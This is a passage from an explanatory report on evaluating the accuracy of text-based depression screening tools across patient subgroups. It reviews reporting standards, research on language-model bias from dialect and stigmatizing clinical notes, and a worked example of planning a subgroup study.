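Authors should disclose whether they cleaned and prepared the data similarly across sociodemographic groups. The example tool's developer might run a spelling corrector on every message before scoring it. This applies the same step to every group, but the corrector could turn a Spanish word for sadness into an unrelated English one. The developer would discover this only by checking how the corrector performs for each group.

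Authors should also report whether they assessed the outcome consistently across groups. If the assessment involves judgment, as a diagnostic interview for depression does, they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. If all the interviewers spoke only English, for example, readers would have reason to doubt the count of depressed patients among those who speak another language.

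If the developer recalibrates the model for a particular group, the paper should describe the change and the updated model's performance. Authors also have to explain how they chose the size of the study and why it was large enough to answer the research question. This requirement doesn't ensure that each group is large enough to assess separately. If the research question concerns overall sensitivity, 100 depressed patients may be enough, even if only 20 of them belong to the group with the worst results.

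The checklist for abstracts has a more serious weakness, because it tells authors to give accuracy figures with confidence intervals but none of its 13 items mentions subgroups or fairness. The example tool's developer could put the overall sensitivity of 78% in the abstract and leave the subgroup figures of 85% and 50% for a table near the end of the paper. This would satisfy both checklists, and a buyer who read only the abstract would not see the gap.

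TRIPOD+AI covers how to report a model and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate one (Collins et al.). A paper can therefore follow every item and still describe a tool that no clinic should use. "TRIPOD+AI compliant" in a sales brochure means, at most, that the company disclosed how it developed and evaluated its tool.

#### When "low risk of bias" does not mean fair

Of these documents, readers are most likely to misunderstand PROBAST+AI (Moons et al.), because it uses "risk of bias" to mean the risk of systematic error in the estimate of a model's accuracy. It uses "algorithmic bias" for predictions that benefit or disadvantage certain groups without a justified reason.

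Suppose the developer of the example tool runs an excellent study. The patients represent those in the intended clinics, interviewers speak each patient's preferred language, and nobody sees the tool's flags before making a diagnosis. The study finds a sensitivity of 50% among patients whose first language is not English. An assessor could rate the study at low risk of bias because the estimate is trustworthy, even though the tool misses half the depressed patients in that group.

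A study at high risk of bias can also make a tool look fair. This could happen if a developer reported equal sensitivity in every group after counting only diagnoses that doctors had already made, and doctors had overlooked more cases in some groups than in others.

PROBAST+AI can still help a reviewer examine subgroup results. Its questions cover whether the participants were representative and whether researchers measured inputs and outcomes the same way for everyone. Moons and colleagues also discuss fairness in the accompanying explanations. A reviewer could answer the questions once for the whole study and again for each important group. For the example tool, the sample might be large enough for native English speakers but too small for other patients.

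The PROBAST+AI paper suggests that regulators could use the tool to review software submitted as a medical device, and that health professionals could use it before buying a model. Neither is required to use it. A hospital that does should ask for the answers to the individual questions, since the overall rating could conceal a problem in one patient group.

#### Choosing groups before seeing the results

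Reporting checklists mostly leave authors to decide whose results to examine. To guide that choice, Alderman and colleagues recommend that developers identify groups at risk of worse performance in advance, using published evidence, clinical experts, people with relevant experience and analysis of the data. The characteristics they list for consideration include language, which is missing from the subgroups FDA names in its draft guidance.

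Developers should then report accuracy for each chosen group, with a measure of uncertainty, and compare it with the other groups and the overall figure. The comparison between groups is more informative because the overall figure includes the poorly served group. For the example tool, that group's 50% accuracy is 35 percentage points below the result for native speakers but only 28 points below the overall 78%. If the group made up half the cases, the gap between its accuracy and the overall figure would shrink to 17.5 points, even though the tool would be no more accurate for either group.

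Alderman and colleagues also recommend looking for unexpected differences beyond the chosen groups, including in combinations such as young women. This could uncover a real problem, but it also produces false alarms. If a tool is equally accurate in 20 groups and the developer runs an independent test on each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. An unexpected result should therefore lead to a new study, and the paper should state which comparisons the developer planned.

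These results should also include small groups, even when their figures are uncertain. If developers have no data on a chosen group, they should explain that they can't calculate a result for it. However, publishing detailed data on very small groups can identify patients, so dataset curators may need to release totals instead of individual records. For the example tool, a table showing that it found 10 of 20 cases would usually reveal little about any one person, but a single clinic's table listing one depressed patient over 75 who speaks Tagalog might identify her.

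#### How often researchers report fairness

Evidence so far suggests that publishing a checklist does little by itself to improve reporting on fairness. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a systematic review of software that reads breast cancer pathology reports, assessed nine studies against TRIPOD+AI. Only one fully reported how it addressed fairness, and six did not report this at all. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and also found that few addressed fairness or bias.

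These are small reviews in specialties far from mental health. Some of the researchers may have finished their work before the checklists appeared, and fairness may seem less relevant to someone extracting a tumor's size from a report. Still, both reviews cover language-processing software, and the researchers did much better at reporting ordinary items such as data sources or study objectives. Journals would probably get more subgroup results by requiring them for publication than by recommending a checklist.

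### Accreditation and professional bodies

The Joint Commission, a private organization, inspects hospitals and other health organizations and accredits those that meet its requirements. Medicare accepts this accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal health and safety conditions, so hospitals have a strong financial reason to meet the Joint Commission's standards.

In June 2025, The Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the nonprofit whose model cards some health systems use. The partners aim to spread good AI practices to more than 80% of US health care organizations and programs. On September 17, CHAI (2025) announced the partners' first joint guidance.

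The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) guidance is not a condition of accreditation. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes it as non-binding and voluntary, and includes risk and bias assessment among its topics. The guidance has seven elements, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists others, including governance, privacy, data security and ongoing quality monitoring.

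The trade publication 24x7 describes the recommendations as high-level and reports that they call for policies on local validation, which means testing a tool on an organization's own patients. Local validation is sensible for a text-based tool because patients and clinicians write differently from place to place. But validating by subgroup is hard. In the example population, 10% of patients whose first language is not English have depression, so a clinic would have to interview about 200 of them to find 20 cases. Even then, its estimate would be as imprecise as the developer's. Few primary care practices could afford this alone. Several clinics could pool their results, or the developer could pay for the interviews.

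The partners also planned more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification program. Certification would put more pressure on vendors than guidance does, because hospitals could advertise it. An accreditation requirement would add even more pressure, since accredited hospitals might stop buying from vendors that had no subgroup results. But it would not cover every customer of the example tool, because many independent clinics have no Joint Commission accreditation. An accredited clinic should check the commission's current requirements, because the 2025 guidance may be out of date.

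The positions of the other professional bodies are mostly general.

| Body | Main position | Force | Relevance to subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | Policy on AI in health care, with additions in June 2026 | Guides the association's advocacy and does not bind developers | Developers should identify and address bias |
| American Psychiatric Association | App Evaluation Model and comments to FDA | Voluntary advice | Has called for diverse training data |
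| National Academy of Medicine | AI code of conduct, published in 2025 | Voluntary commitments | Includes commitments to equity and to monitoring performance |

In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. The AMA considers transparency, accountability and physician oversight essential whenever AI contributes to a patient's care. Delegates also wanted all health AI to incorporate evidence-based care (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

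Transparency could help with gaps between subgroups if it includes results for each group. Physician oversight does little for patients whom the tool fails to flag. The association's older AI policy, which a 2026 AMA resolution reprints, addresses bias more directly. It supports tools whose makers identify bias, act to address it and avoid worsening health disparities. It does not specify a study design or accuracy measure.

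In 2026 the AMA also called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI in medicine. In a separate document on the White House's AI action plan, it argued that the FDA's authority over AI devices needs modernizing, and that fragmented or duplicative federal rules confuse clinicians and leave gaps.

Risk-based oversight would not by itself ensure that tools are tested on each patient subgroup. The FDA might ask for less evidence about a flag that a nurse reviews than about an autonomous diagnosis, even if most of the cases the flag missed came from one group of patients. A requirement to report results by group would have to apply at every level of risk.

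The American Psychiatric Association's App Evaluation Model helps clinicians assess an app's background, privacy, clinical evidence, ease of use and fit with treatment goals. A psychiatrist could use it to decide whether to recommend a mood journal. The model is less suitable for approving the example tool, which runs inside a clinic's records and needs an accuracy study that individual psychiatrists can't carry out.

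### Conflicts between the standards

The testing Standards and the STANDING Together recommendations differ on small groups. Under the Standards, developers who use scores to predict a later result should check whether the predictions work equally well across groups, if the samples are large enough. The STANDING Together recommendations call for a result for every chosen group, with its uncertainty, unless there are no data at all. This second approach is better for the example tool. The figure of 50% from 20 patients is imprecise, but a clinic that sees it can give patients in that group a questionnaire. Without the figure, the clinic may assume the tool works for them.

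The documents also differ on whether to correct a gap by treating groups differently. Collins and colleagues include an item on recalibrating models for particular groups, but only to inform readers. Alderman and colleagues want developers to report any thresholds that vary by group, but they do not endorse statistical fairness methods because researchers still disagree about their validity. A developer who lowered the threshold for one ethnic group could therefore satisfy both documents and still create a legal problem for the clinic.

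None of the standards sets a maximum acceptable difference in accuracy between groups. According to the testing Standards, applicable laws may define what counts as a significant difference and what to do about it. But US law contains no such figure for most clinical AI tools. Alderman and colleagues leave developers, evaluators and auditors to decide what difference is acceptable.

If developers alone choose the limit, they can set it after seeing the results. For example, a company whose tool has a 12-point gap has a reason to set the limit at 15.

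Two general risk-management documents offer a partial remedy. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, manufacturers set their criteria for acceptable risk in a plan before they evaluate the risks. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 for voluntary use, calls for organizations to document their evaluation of fairness and bias, then decide explicitly whether to go ahead with the system. The developer of the example tool could combine these steps in a dated document that states its limit and names the person who will decide whether to release the tool if the results exceed that limit.

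The type of limit matters as much as its value. A developer might allow a gap of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity between groups. A tool that finds 95% of cases in one group and 82% in the other would then fail, while one that finds 72% and 70% would pass, even though the first finds more cases in both groups. A minimum sensitivity of 80% for every group would reverse the result, but used alone it would also accept a tool that finds 99% of cases in one group and 80% in the other.

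## How text-based screening fails some groups

When a tool exceeds its developer's limit on group differences, the result does not show why. The example tool misses half of the depressed patients whose first language is not English, which could have several causes. These patients may describe depression in words the tool does not associate with it. The tool may misinterpret their spelling or grammar. Clinicians may write less about these patients' moods. Doctors may also have overlooked depression in similar patients whose records the developer used to train the tool.

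Most studies of these causes examine one at a time, often using social media posts or invented cases instead of messages to a clinic. Many of the language models in these studies are now out of date. Their error rates are a poor guide to current products, but an assessor should still test for the same kinds of error.

### People express depression differently

A text-based screening tool depends on statistical links between words and illness. For example, depressed people tend to use "I", "me", "my" and negative words more often than others. If these links are weaker in one group, the tool has less evidence about that group, however well it processes the text.

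In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether the link between language and depression differs between Black and White Americans. Their 868 participants, half Black and half White, shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The two groups had similar ages and proportions of women. White participants with more severe depression used "I" words more often, but among Black participants the use of these words did not vary with severity. Five clusters of negative language, on themes such as worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, followed the same pattern.

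The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's posts to predict questionnaire scores. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Posts used for training | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

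In this study, the model trained on White participants' posts accounted for about 15% of the variation in severity among White participants but less than 2% among Black participants, based on squared correlations. Training on Black participants' own posts did not help, although developers often blame unrepresentative data when a tool fails a minority group.

Black participants also used "I" words more often, whether or not they were depressed. If the example tool's score rose with each "I", it could produce more false alarms among Black patients without getting better at finding those with depression.

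De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objected that Facebook is public, and that people may hide distress there, especially if they expect prejudice, but express it more openly in private. This is a strong objection to applying the result directly to clinics, since patients have more reason to be candid with a nurse than with acquaintances on Facebook. Rai and colleagues also acknowledged that depression might appear in features they had not measured, such as other kinds of words or tone of voice. Neither paper tested private messages to a clinic, so the developer of the example tool would have to check whether the difference occurs there.

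In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) used transcripts of clinical interviews with fewer than 200 people, which are closer to clinical conversation than Facebook posts are. They compared GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with a smaller model that they trained for the task. The smaller model's sensitivity differed by 14 percentage points between men and women. The gap was 7 points for GPT-4o-mini when its instructions included one example interview, and it found 74% of depressed men and 81% of depressed women.

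Racial gaps persisted, and telling GPT-4o-mini to treat everyone equally did not effectively reduce them. But only three Hispanic participants had depression, so one person's result could change that group's sensitivity by 33 percentage points. The sample is too small to show whether a newer model would do better.

Age and language may also affect accuracy. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) used several older models to classify the severity of depression from short speech transcripts in English, Spanish and Dutch. The models' accuracy varied noticeably between languages, and age made a larger and more consistent difference than gender. The researchers had balanced their data by age and gender, so unequal group sizes in that dataset do not explain the age differences. A developer who compared only men with women could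 miss the larger differences by age.

### The same symptoms in different words

A tool can also be less accurate for some patients than for others who report the same symptoms but differ in dialect or literacy, two traits that FDA's August 2026 discussion paper mentions. Researchers can test for this by keeping the clinical facts constant and changing only the wording.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,954 medical cases, some from patients' posts on Reddit. In some versions they swapped or removed the patient's gender. In others they made the patient's description more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant. Five language models judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Ten physicians judged a subset of the cases.

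On the original cases, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate, slightly better than the physicians at 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the description was more colorful. This may be because GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, changed their medical meaning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewriting. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. The medical model MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3 points, although it had been the least accurate on the original cases.

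All five models are older, and the researchers varied tone instead of comparing patient groups. Sensitivity to tone becomes bias only if some groups write more often in the tone that causes errors. The models were also more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and rewriting increased this tendency. A similar weakness in the example tool might therefore produce false flags instead of missed cases.

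The evidence on dialect comes from software that detects emotions. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) labeled the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half had many features of African American Vernacular English, and only African American annotators fluent in the dialect determined the labels for those. Among tweets that expressed no anger, SpanEmo, a widely used program, wrongly detected it in 60% of the dialect tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high for the dialect tweets as for the others.

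For depression screening, missing sadness may matter more than wrongly detecting anger. SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in the dialect tweets, and the other leading models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. These figures are less certain than those for anger because the annotators often disagreed about sadness. The tweets also date from 2010 to 2014, and tweets differ from messages to a nurse. Still, a depression screening tool could make the same error by classifying a patient's despair as irritation.

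Researchers who rewrite messages may exaggerate a dialect or tone, so it is useful to test real people's writing too. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots. To the end of each, they added the same question about whether a particular symptom required medical attention. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers did not depend on the patient's demographic traits.

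Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on almost half of the medical questions. Across those questions, the models more often told Black users to seek care. Their answers also varied with users' age and region of birth. However, the researchers chose questions on which each model was uncertain, so ordinary questions might show fewer differences. The conversations also varied in topic, so a model might have reacted to what people discussed as well as how they wrote.

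Language models can make more triage errors when patients write in Roman letters instead of their language's native script, because the same word can be spelled many ways. *Script Gap (2025)* tested models on real messages from patients of a maternal health organization in India, who wrote Indian languages in both forms. The study estimates that Roman spelling could lead to nearly 2 million excess triage errors. A US clinic could receive similar messages if patients typed Hindi or Arabic on an English keyboard.

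The example tool has a known weakness in detecting depression in English written by people who learned the language later in life, and none of these studies measured how well software does this. Their findings on spelling and region of birth make it plausible that wording affects detection, but only a direct test could show how much of the tool's 35-point gap comes from wording.

### What clinicians write and leave out

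The example tool also reads clinicians' notes, in which the clinician has already interpreted the patient's words. A clinician may write that a patient "still has 10/10 pain" or that he "is insisting" that he does. Both report the same symptom, but the second casts doubt on it. Researchers use the term "stigmatizing language" for wording that doubts, blames or belittles a patient.

*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatizing language in 43% to 59% of admission notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. Clinicians can also copy this language from one note into the next, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out, so one doctor's remark may affect a tool's output for years.

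Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, measured how stigmatizing language in patient notes affected the treatment choices of nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then made versions with 1 to 21 stigmatizing phrases or sentences but identical vital signs and test results. For each version, they varied the patient's name and traits such as age, gender and race. The models chose a treatment from four options.

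All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the note contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Expressions of doubt affected treatment most. The patient's stated race, gender and age had far less influence than stigmatizing language. The models date from April 2025 to March 2026, which makes them newer than those in most of the other studies. This suggests that a common check for bias, changing "Black" to "White" in a test note, may no longer detect the most important problem.

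The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, possibly because no laboratory test can confirm a patient's account of it. Depression also lacks such a test, so a depression tool may be vulnerable too. But Huang and colleagues tested no psychiatric condition, used invented notes, and scored more intensive care as better, which is not always true. Stigmatizing language might also move a depression score in either direction. A note that a patient "claims to feel hopeless" might lower the score, while one describing the patient as "angry and demanding" might raise it.

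Letting the models reason at length before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having a model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, apparently because the models failed to detect much of the wording that influenced them.

Stigmatizing language causes a difference between groups only if clinicians use it more about some groups than others. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* found that its use in childbirth notes was associated with patients' race and ethnicity. That study covered only two hospitals in one health system, and the researchers had to estimate race and ethnicity for many patients. A developer should therefore measure how use of this language differs between groups in its own clinics' notes.

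Notes can also leave out evidence. If a clinician never asks about mood, the tool has no answer to process. *Suicide Prevention Among People of Different Races and Ethnicities* found that Black patients in large health systems were 12% to 20% less likely than others to be screened for suicidal thoughts, after adjusting for age, sex and health system. Asian patients were 5% to 15% more likely to be screened. A tool that treats a missing answer as a sign of low risk would then underestimate risk more often among Black patients.

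A short note could have the same effect, for example if a clinician writes less after a visit through an interpreter, though there is less direct evidence for this than for stigmatizing language. Modern models may handle gaps better than older software, but no model can recover a symptom that nobody recorded. In emergency triage, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found language models more robust to changed or missing data than conventional machine learning.

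### Labels that repeat missed diagnoses

The cheapest way to label training examples "depressed" or "not depressed" is to use diagnoses already in patients' records, but these omit cases that clinicians overlooked or never saw.

Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have depression. Doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in the first group but only 50% in the second. A model that fits these diagnoses perfectly will give the first group an average score of 0.08 and the second an average of 0.05, although depression is equally common in both. With a single threshold, it will tend to miss more cases in the second group. It will also look well calibrated if the developer checks it against the same diagnoses.

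The most detailed evidence of how unequal records can affect a model comes from suicide prediction. In a 2021 *JAMA Psychiatry* study, Yates Coley and colleagues used data from nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits in seven health systems. They built two models to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit, training them on half of the patients and testing them on the other half.

The models used coded data such as age, race, diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier visits and PHQ-9 answers, not free text. The study is therefore evidence about records and labels rather than how software processes language. It is relevant to text-based screening because a developer might use the same kinds of recorded diagnoses as training labels.

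The table gives results for the simpler model, a logistic regression. Sensitivity here is the share of visits followed by suicide that the model placed in the top 10% by risk.

| Patients | Visits followed by suicide, whole study | Area under the curve | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 0.83 | 62% (59% to 65%) |
| Black | 65 | 0.78 | 10% (0% to 23%) |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 313 | 0.64 | 28% (21% to 35%) |

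*Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports good performance for Hispanic and Asian patients. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the area under the curve was 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 expected from chance. The researchers' second model, which used more complex machine learning, was no more even across groups, although they had expected it to be.

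The area under the curve was only slightly lower for Black patients than for White patients, but just 10% of Black patients' high-risk visits reached the cutoff for the whole population. The model probably gave Black patients lower scores overall, because it could use race as an input and recorded suicide was about a fifth as common after their visits as after White patients' visits. The 10% figure is very imprecise, however, because the test half of the data would have included only about 30 high-risk visits by Black patients.

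Some of the difference in recorded suicide between groups may be an error. Coley and colleagues suggested that officials may misclassify suicides in some groups as accidents. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, a systematic review, describes research on written accounts of violent deaths in 37 states, in which a model that used race-specific accounts was significantly better at identifying suicides among Black people. If death records miss some suicides, a prediction model trained on them will underestimate the risk.

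The researchers also suggested that barriers to care and biased diagnosis leave some patients with less informative records. Another explanation, from Coley (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021), is that standard methods maximize accuracy across the whole population, so performance in the largest group outweighs performance in smaller ones. The researchers could not determine how much each cause contributed.

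Unequal performance is not inevitable. Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity*, tested a model on about 1.4 million mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. Healio (2023) reported that the area under the curve was 0.85 and varied little between racial and ethnic groups. Sensitivity varied more and was only 28% in one group at a threshold that gave 95% specificity.

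Two other studies also found small differences. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* covered more than 2 million visits and reported similar performance across age, sex, racial and ethnic groups. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* tested a model for adolescents. The model's area under the curve was 0.79 for Black patients and 0.82 for White patients, a difference that chance could explain. The study was a better test than many because it included 200 Black adolescents who had attempted suicide.

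The outcome and setting may explain why these results are more encouraging than Coley's. Suicide attempts are more common than suicide deaths, which gives a model more cases to learn from, and emergency patients have already reached care. But small samples can make a model look better or worse than it is. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, sensitivity for Black patients was sometimes zero, though one of the test groups included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide.

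These reassuring results also come from coded records and questionnaires, and there is less evidence for models that use notes. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* describes a model that included social circumstances extracted from clinical notes. Most of the patients were men, so the researchers focused on fairness by gender and did only limited testing by race.

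### Group membership after redaction

Deleting names and every mention of race would not fully prevent these problems, because indirect clues remain in the text.

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, found that machine learning models could identify a patient's race from clinical notes even after explicit indicators of race were removed. Human experts could not do so accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced existing bias in treatment decisions.

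This finding makes the labeling problem harder to fix. If doctors diagnose depression less often in one group, a model can learn the lower rate from subtle clues in the text, even when the developer has removed the race field. A committee that read the redacted notes and found nothing suspicious would have little assurance that the clues were gone. The developer would need to test for them by training a separate model to predict race from the notes.

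Language models can also store information about a patient's group. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) located gender information inside three open models and found that altering it changed their predictions of depression risk. Information about race was spread more widely within the models and was harder to alter.

A tool causes harm when it uses a patient's group to reproduce a difference in diagnosis or care that does not reflect a difference in illness. Being able to infer the group does not prove that the tool is biased. Depression is more common among women, for example, so a model that uses gender might be more accurate for both sexes.

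### Signs of each failure

Several of these failures can occur together, and most can produce the same low sensitivity in one group. The signs below can help an assessor tell them apart, but none is conclusive alone.

| Failure | Sign an assessor would notice |
|---|---|
| Patients in one group express depression in words the tool does not associate with it | Within that group, scores barely rise as depression becomes more severe, even if the average score is normal or high |
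| The tool reacts to dialect, spelling, tone or second-language grammar | The score changes when someone rewrites a message, although clinicians who speak the patient's language or dialect judge the meaning to be the same |
| Stigmatizing language in notes distorts the score | The score changes when a doubting or blaming sentence replaces a neutral one, or the gap between groups shrinks when the tool reads only patients' own messages |
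| Clinicians recorded too little | Missed cases are concentrated among patients with short notes or no mood questions, and the gap shrinks when the assessor compares patients with similar amounts of text |
| Training labels omit undiagnosed cases | The tool performs well against recorded diagnoses but much worse against independent interviews, especially in one group |
| One threshold suits the largest group but not others | The area under the curve is similar across groups, but sensitivity at the clinic's threshold is not |
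| The tool infers group membership from redacted text | A separate model can predict the group from the redacted text, and equally ill patients receive different average scores depending on their group |

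## Running a subgroup assessment, with a worked example

A subgroup assessment has eight steps: define the intended use, choose the groups, choose a reference standard, set sample sizes and limits, test, investigate, decide, and document. No agency requires this exact sequence. The developer should finish the first four steps before seeing any results.

Suppose the maker of the example tool has retrained it since the study that found sensitivities of 85% and 50%, and now tests it on 4,600 different adults. Group A is the 4,000 whose first language is English, and group B is the other 600. All counts for the tool are invented.

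### Fix the intended use

The intended use determines which patients belong in the study and which errors matter most, so "detects depression" is too vague. A better statement is that the tool flags adults in primary care who write to the clinic in English and are not currently diagnosed with or being treated for depression, so that a nurse can offer them a questionnaire.

Patients already in treatment are easy to find, but including them can inflate the tool's measured sensitivity. Their notes probably mention antidepressants, so the tool would flag them easily. If 100 of the 400 depressed people in group A were already in treatment and the tool flagged all of them, an overall sensitivity of 85% would mean only 80% (240 of 300) among the untreated people it is supposed to find. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues,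 2021) notes that studies of depression questionnaires sometimes include such patients, although nobody would screen them in practice.

### Choose the groups

FDA's draft list of subgroups is a starting point, but the assessment of a text-based tool also needs results by first language, dialect and literacy. Health records rarely contain all three, so the developer has to plan how to collect them.

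| Characteristic | Best source | Cheaper source and its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First language | Ask participants, and ask when they began using English | The record's "preferred language" field, which may list English for someone who learned it at 30 |
| Dialect | Ask participants how they speak and write at home, or have fluent speakers rate their messages without seeing the scores | Race or home address, which many people's speech does not match |
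| Literacy | Ask how often they need help reading medical instructions, or give a short reading test | Years of schooling, which is only a rough guide |
| Help with writing | Ask whether a relative or a translation program wrote the messages | None |

Software can also estimate a writer's dialect from the text. That would be practical for a million old messages, but the software may make errors on the same messages as the tool. If both are less accurate on short messages, for example, the developer could count the tool's worst errors under the wrong group.

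Dividing patients into more groups leaves fewer in each. In *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness benchmark for clinical risk models, the median subgroup had 308 test patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. To keep groups from getting too small, developers can set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics the analysis combines. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, has settings for both. The developer of the example tool names first language as its main comparison and treats the other comparisons as secondary.

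### Choose a reference standard

| Option | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis already in the record | Costs almost nothing | Omits cases that clinicians overlooked, perhaps more often in one group |
| Questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9 | Takes minutes, so everyone can complete it | Labels many people depressed who are not |
| Fully structured interview | Interviewers without clinical training can read it aloud word for word | Leaves no room for follow-up questions or clinical judgment |
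| Semistructured interview | Comes closest to a careful clinical diagnosis | Needs trained clinicians who speak each patient's language |

In *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool* (2018), Levis, Benedetti and colleagues liken a semistructured interview to a guided diagnostic conversation. They describe fully structured interviews as potentially more reliable but possibly less valid.

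Using a questionnaire instead of an interview as the reference standard can hide a difference in a tool's accuracy between subgroups. Negeri and colleagues combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. At the usual cutoff of 10 points, its sensitivity and specificity were both 85% against semistructured interviews. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, it would therefore correctly flag 85 people with depression and wrongly flag 135 without it.

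Suppose the developer treated all 220 as depressed. If the tool and the questionnaire made their errors independently, a true sensitivity of 85% would appear as 39% and a true sensitivity of 70% as 33%, so a 15-point gap would shrink to 6 points. Real errors probably overlap, which would make the distortion smaller, but it could still bring the measured gap under the tool's limit.

The questionnaire may also measure some groups differently. *Anxiety and depression screening across diverse populations* (2025), a study of US college students, found that men often score lower than women who have the same underlying level of depression. It found no such problem with the PHQ-9 between Black and White students of the same gender. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* (Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox, 2024) also found consistent measurement across subgroups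 of 1,012 multiracial Americans, but all of them spoke English. Negeri and colleagues had too few studies to compare languages, so the comparison the example tool needs most has the least evidence.

Both groups must have the same kind of interview. The PHQ-9's sensitivity was a median of 21% higher against semistructured interviews than against fully structured ones. If the developer could find clinicians to conduct semistructured interviews only for English speakers, and used fully structured interviews for everyone else, the difference between interviews could look like bias in the tool or hide real bias.

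The best choice here is a semistructured interview in each patient's preferred language. To save money, the developer could interview every flagged patient and a random sample of the others, but it would then have to weight the results. Suppose it interviews all 96 flagged patients in group B and finds that 42 have depression, then interviews a random half of the 504 unflagged patients and finds 9 more cases. Without weighting, sensitivity would be 42 of 51, or 82%. But each of those 9 cases represents two patients, so the correct figure is 42 of 60, or 70%.

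### Set sample sizes and limits

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many people with the condition the study includes. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is:

cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points, the developer needs 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05², or about 196 people with depression in each group. If 10% of patients have depression, the developer needs to recruit about 1,960 people per group.

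| Goal | Cases per group | People per group at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points | 196 | 1,960 |
| Estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 points | 323 | 3,230 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a gap when the true figures are 85% and 75% | About 250 | About 2,500 |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 10 points when both true figures are 85% | About 200 | About 2,000 |

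The developer of the example tool plans for 196 cases per group but then enrolls patients as they arrive at its clinics. Group B makes up 13% of these patients and supplies only 60 cases. The developer would have to enroll about 15,000 people to reach 196 cases in group B this way. It should have kept recruiting from group B after group A reached 196 cases.

The developer also requires sensitivity of at least 75% in every group and a gap of no more than 10 percentage points between groups. Without the gap limit, sensitivity could be much lower in one group than in another, and without the minimum, it could be low in all of them.

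The plan must also state how to treat uncertainty. FDA's draft guidance on AI devices says that a main analysis generally should not rest on the point estimate alone. It says a developer can instead compare one end of the confidence interval with a preset goal. In this example, the lower end of each group's interval must be at least 75%, and the upper end of the interval for the gap must be no more than 10 percentage points.

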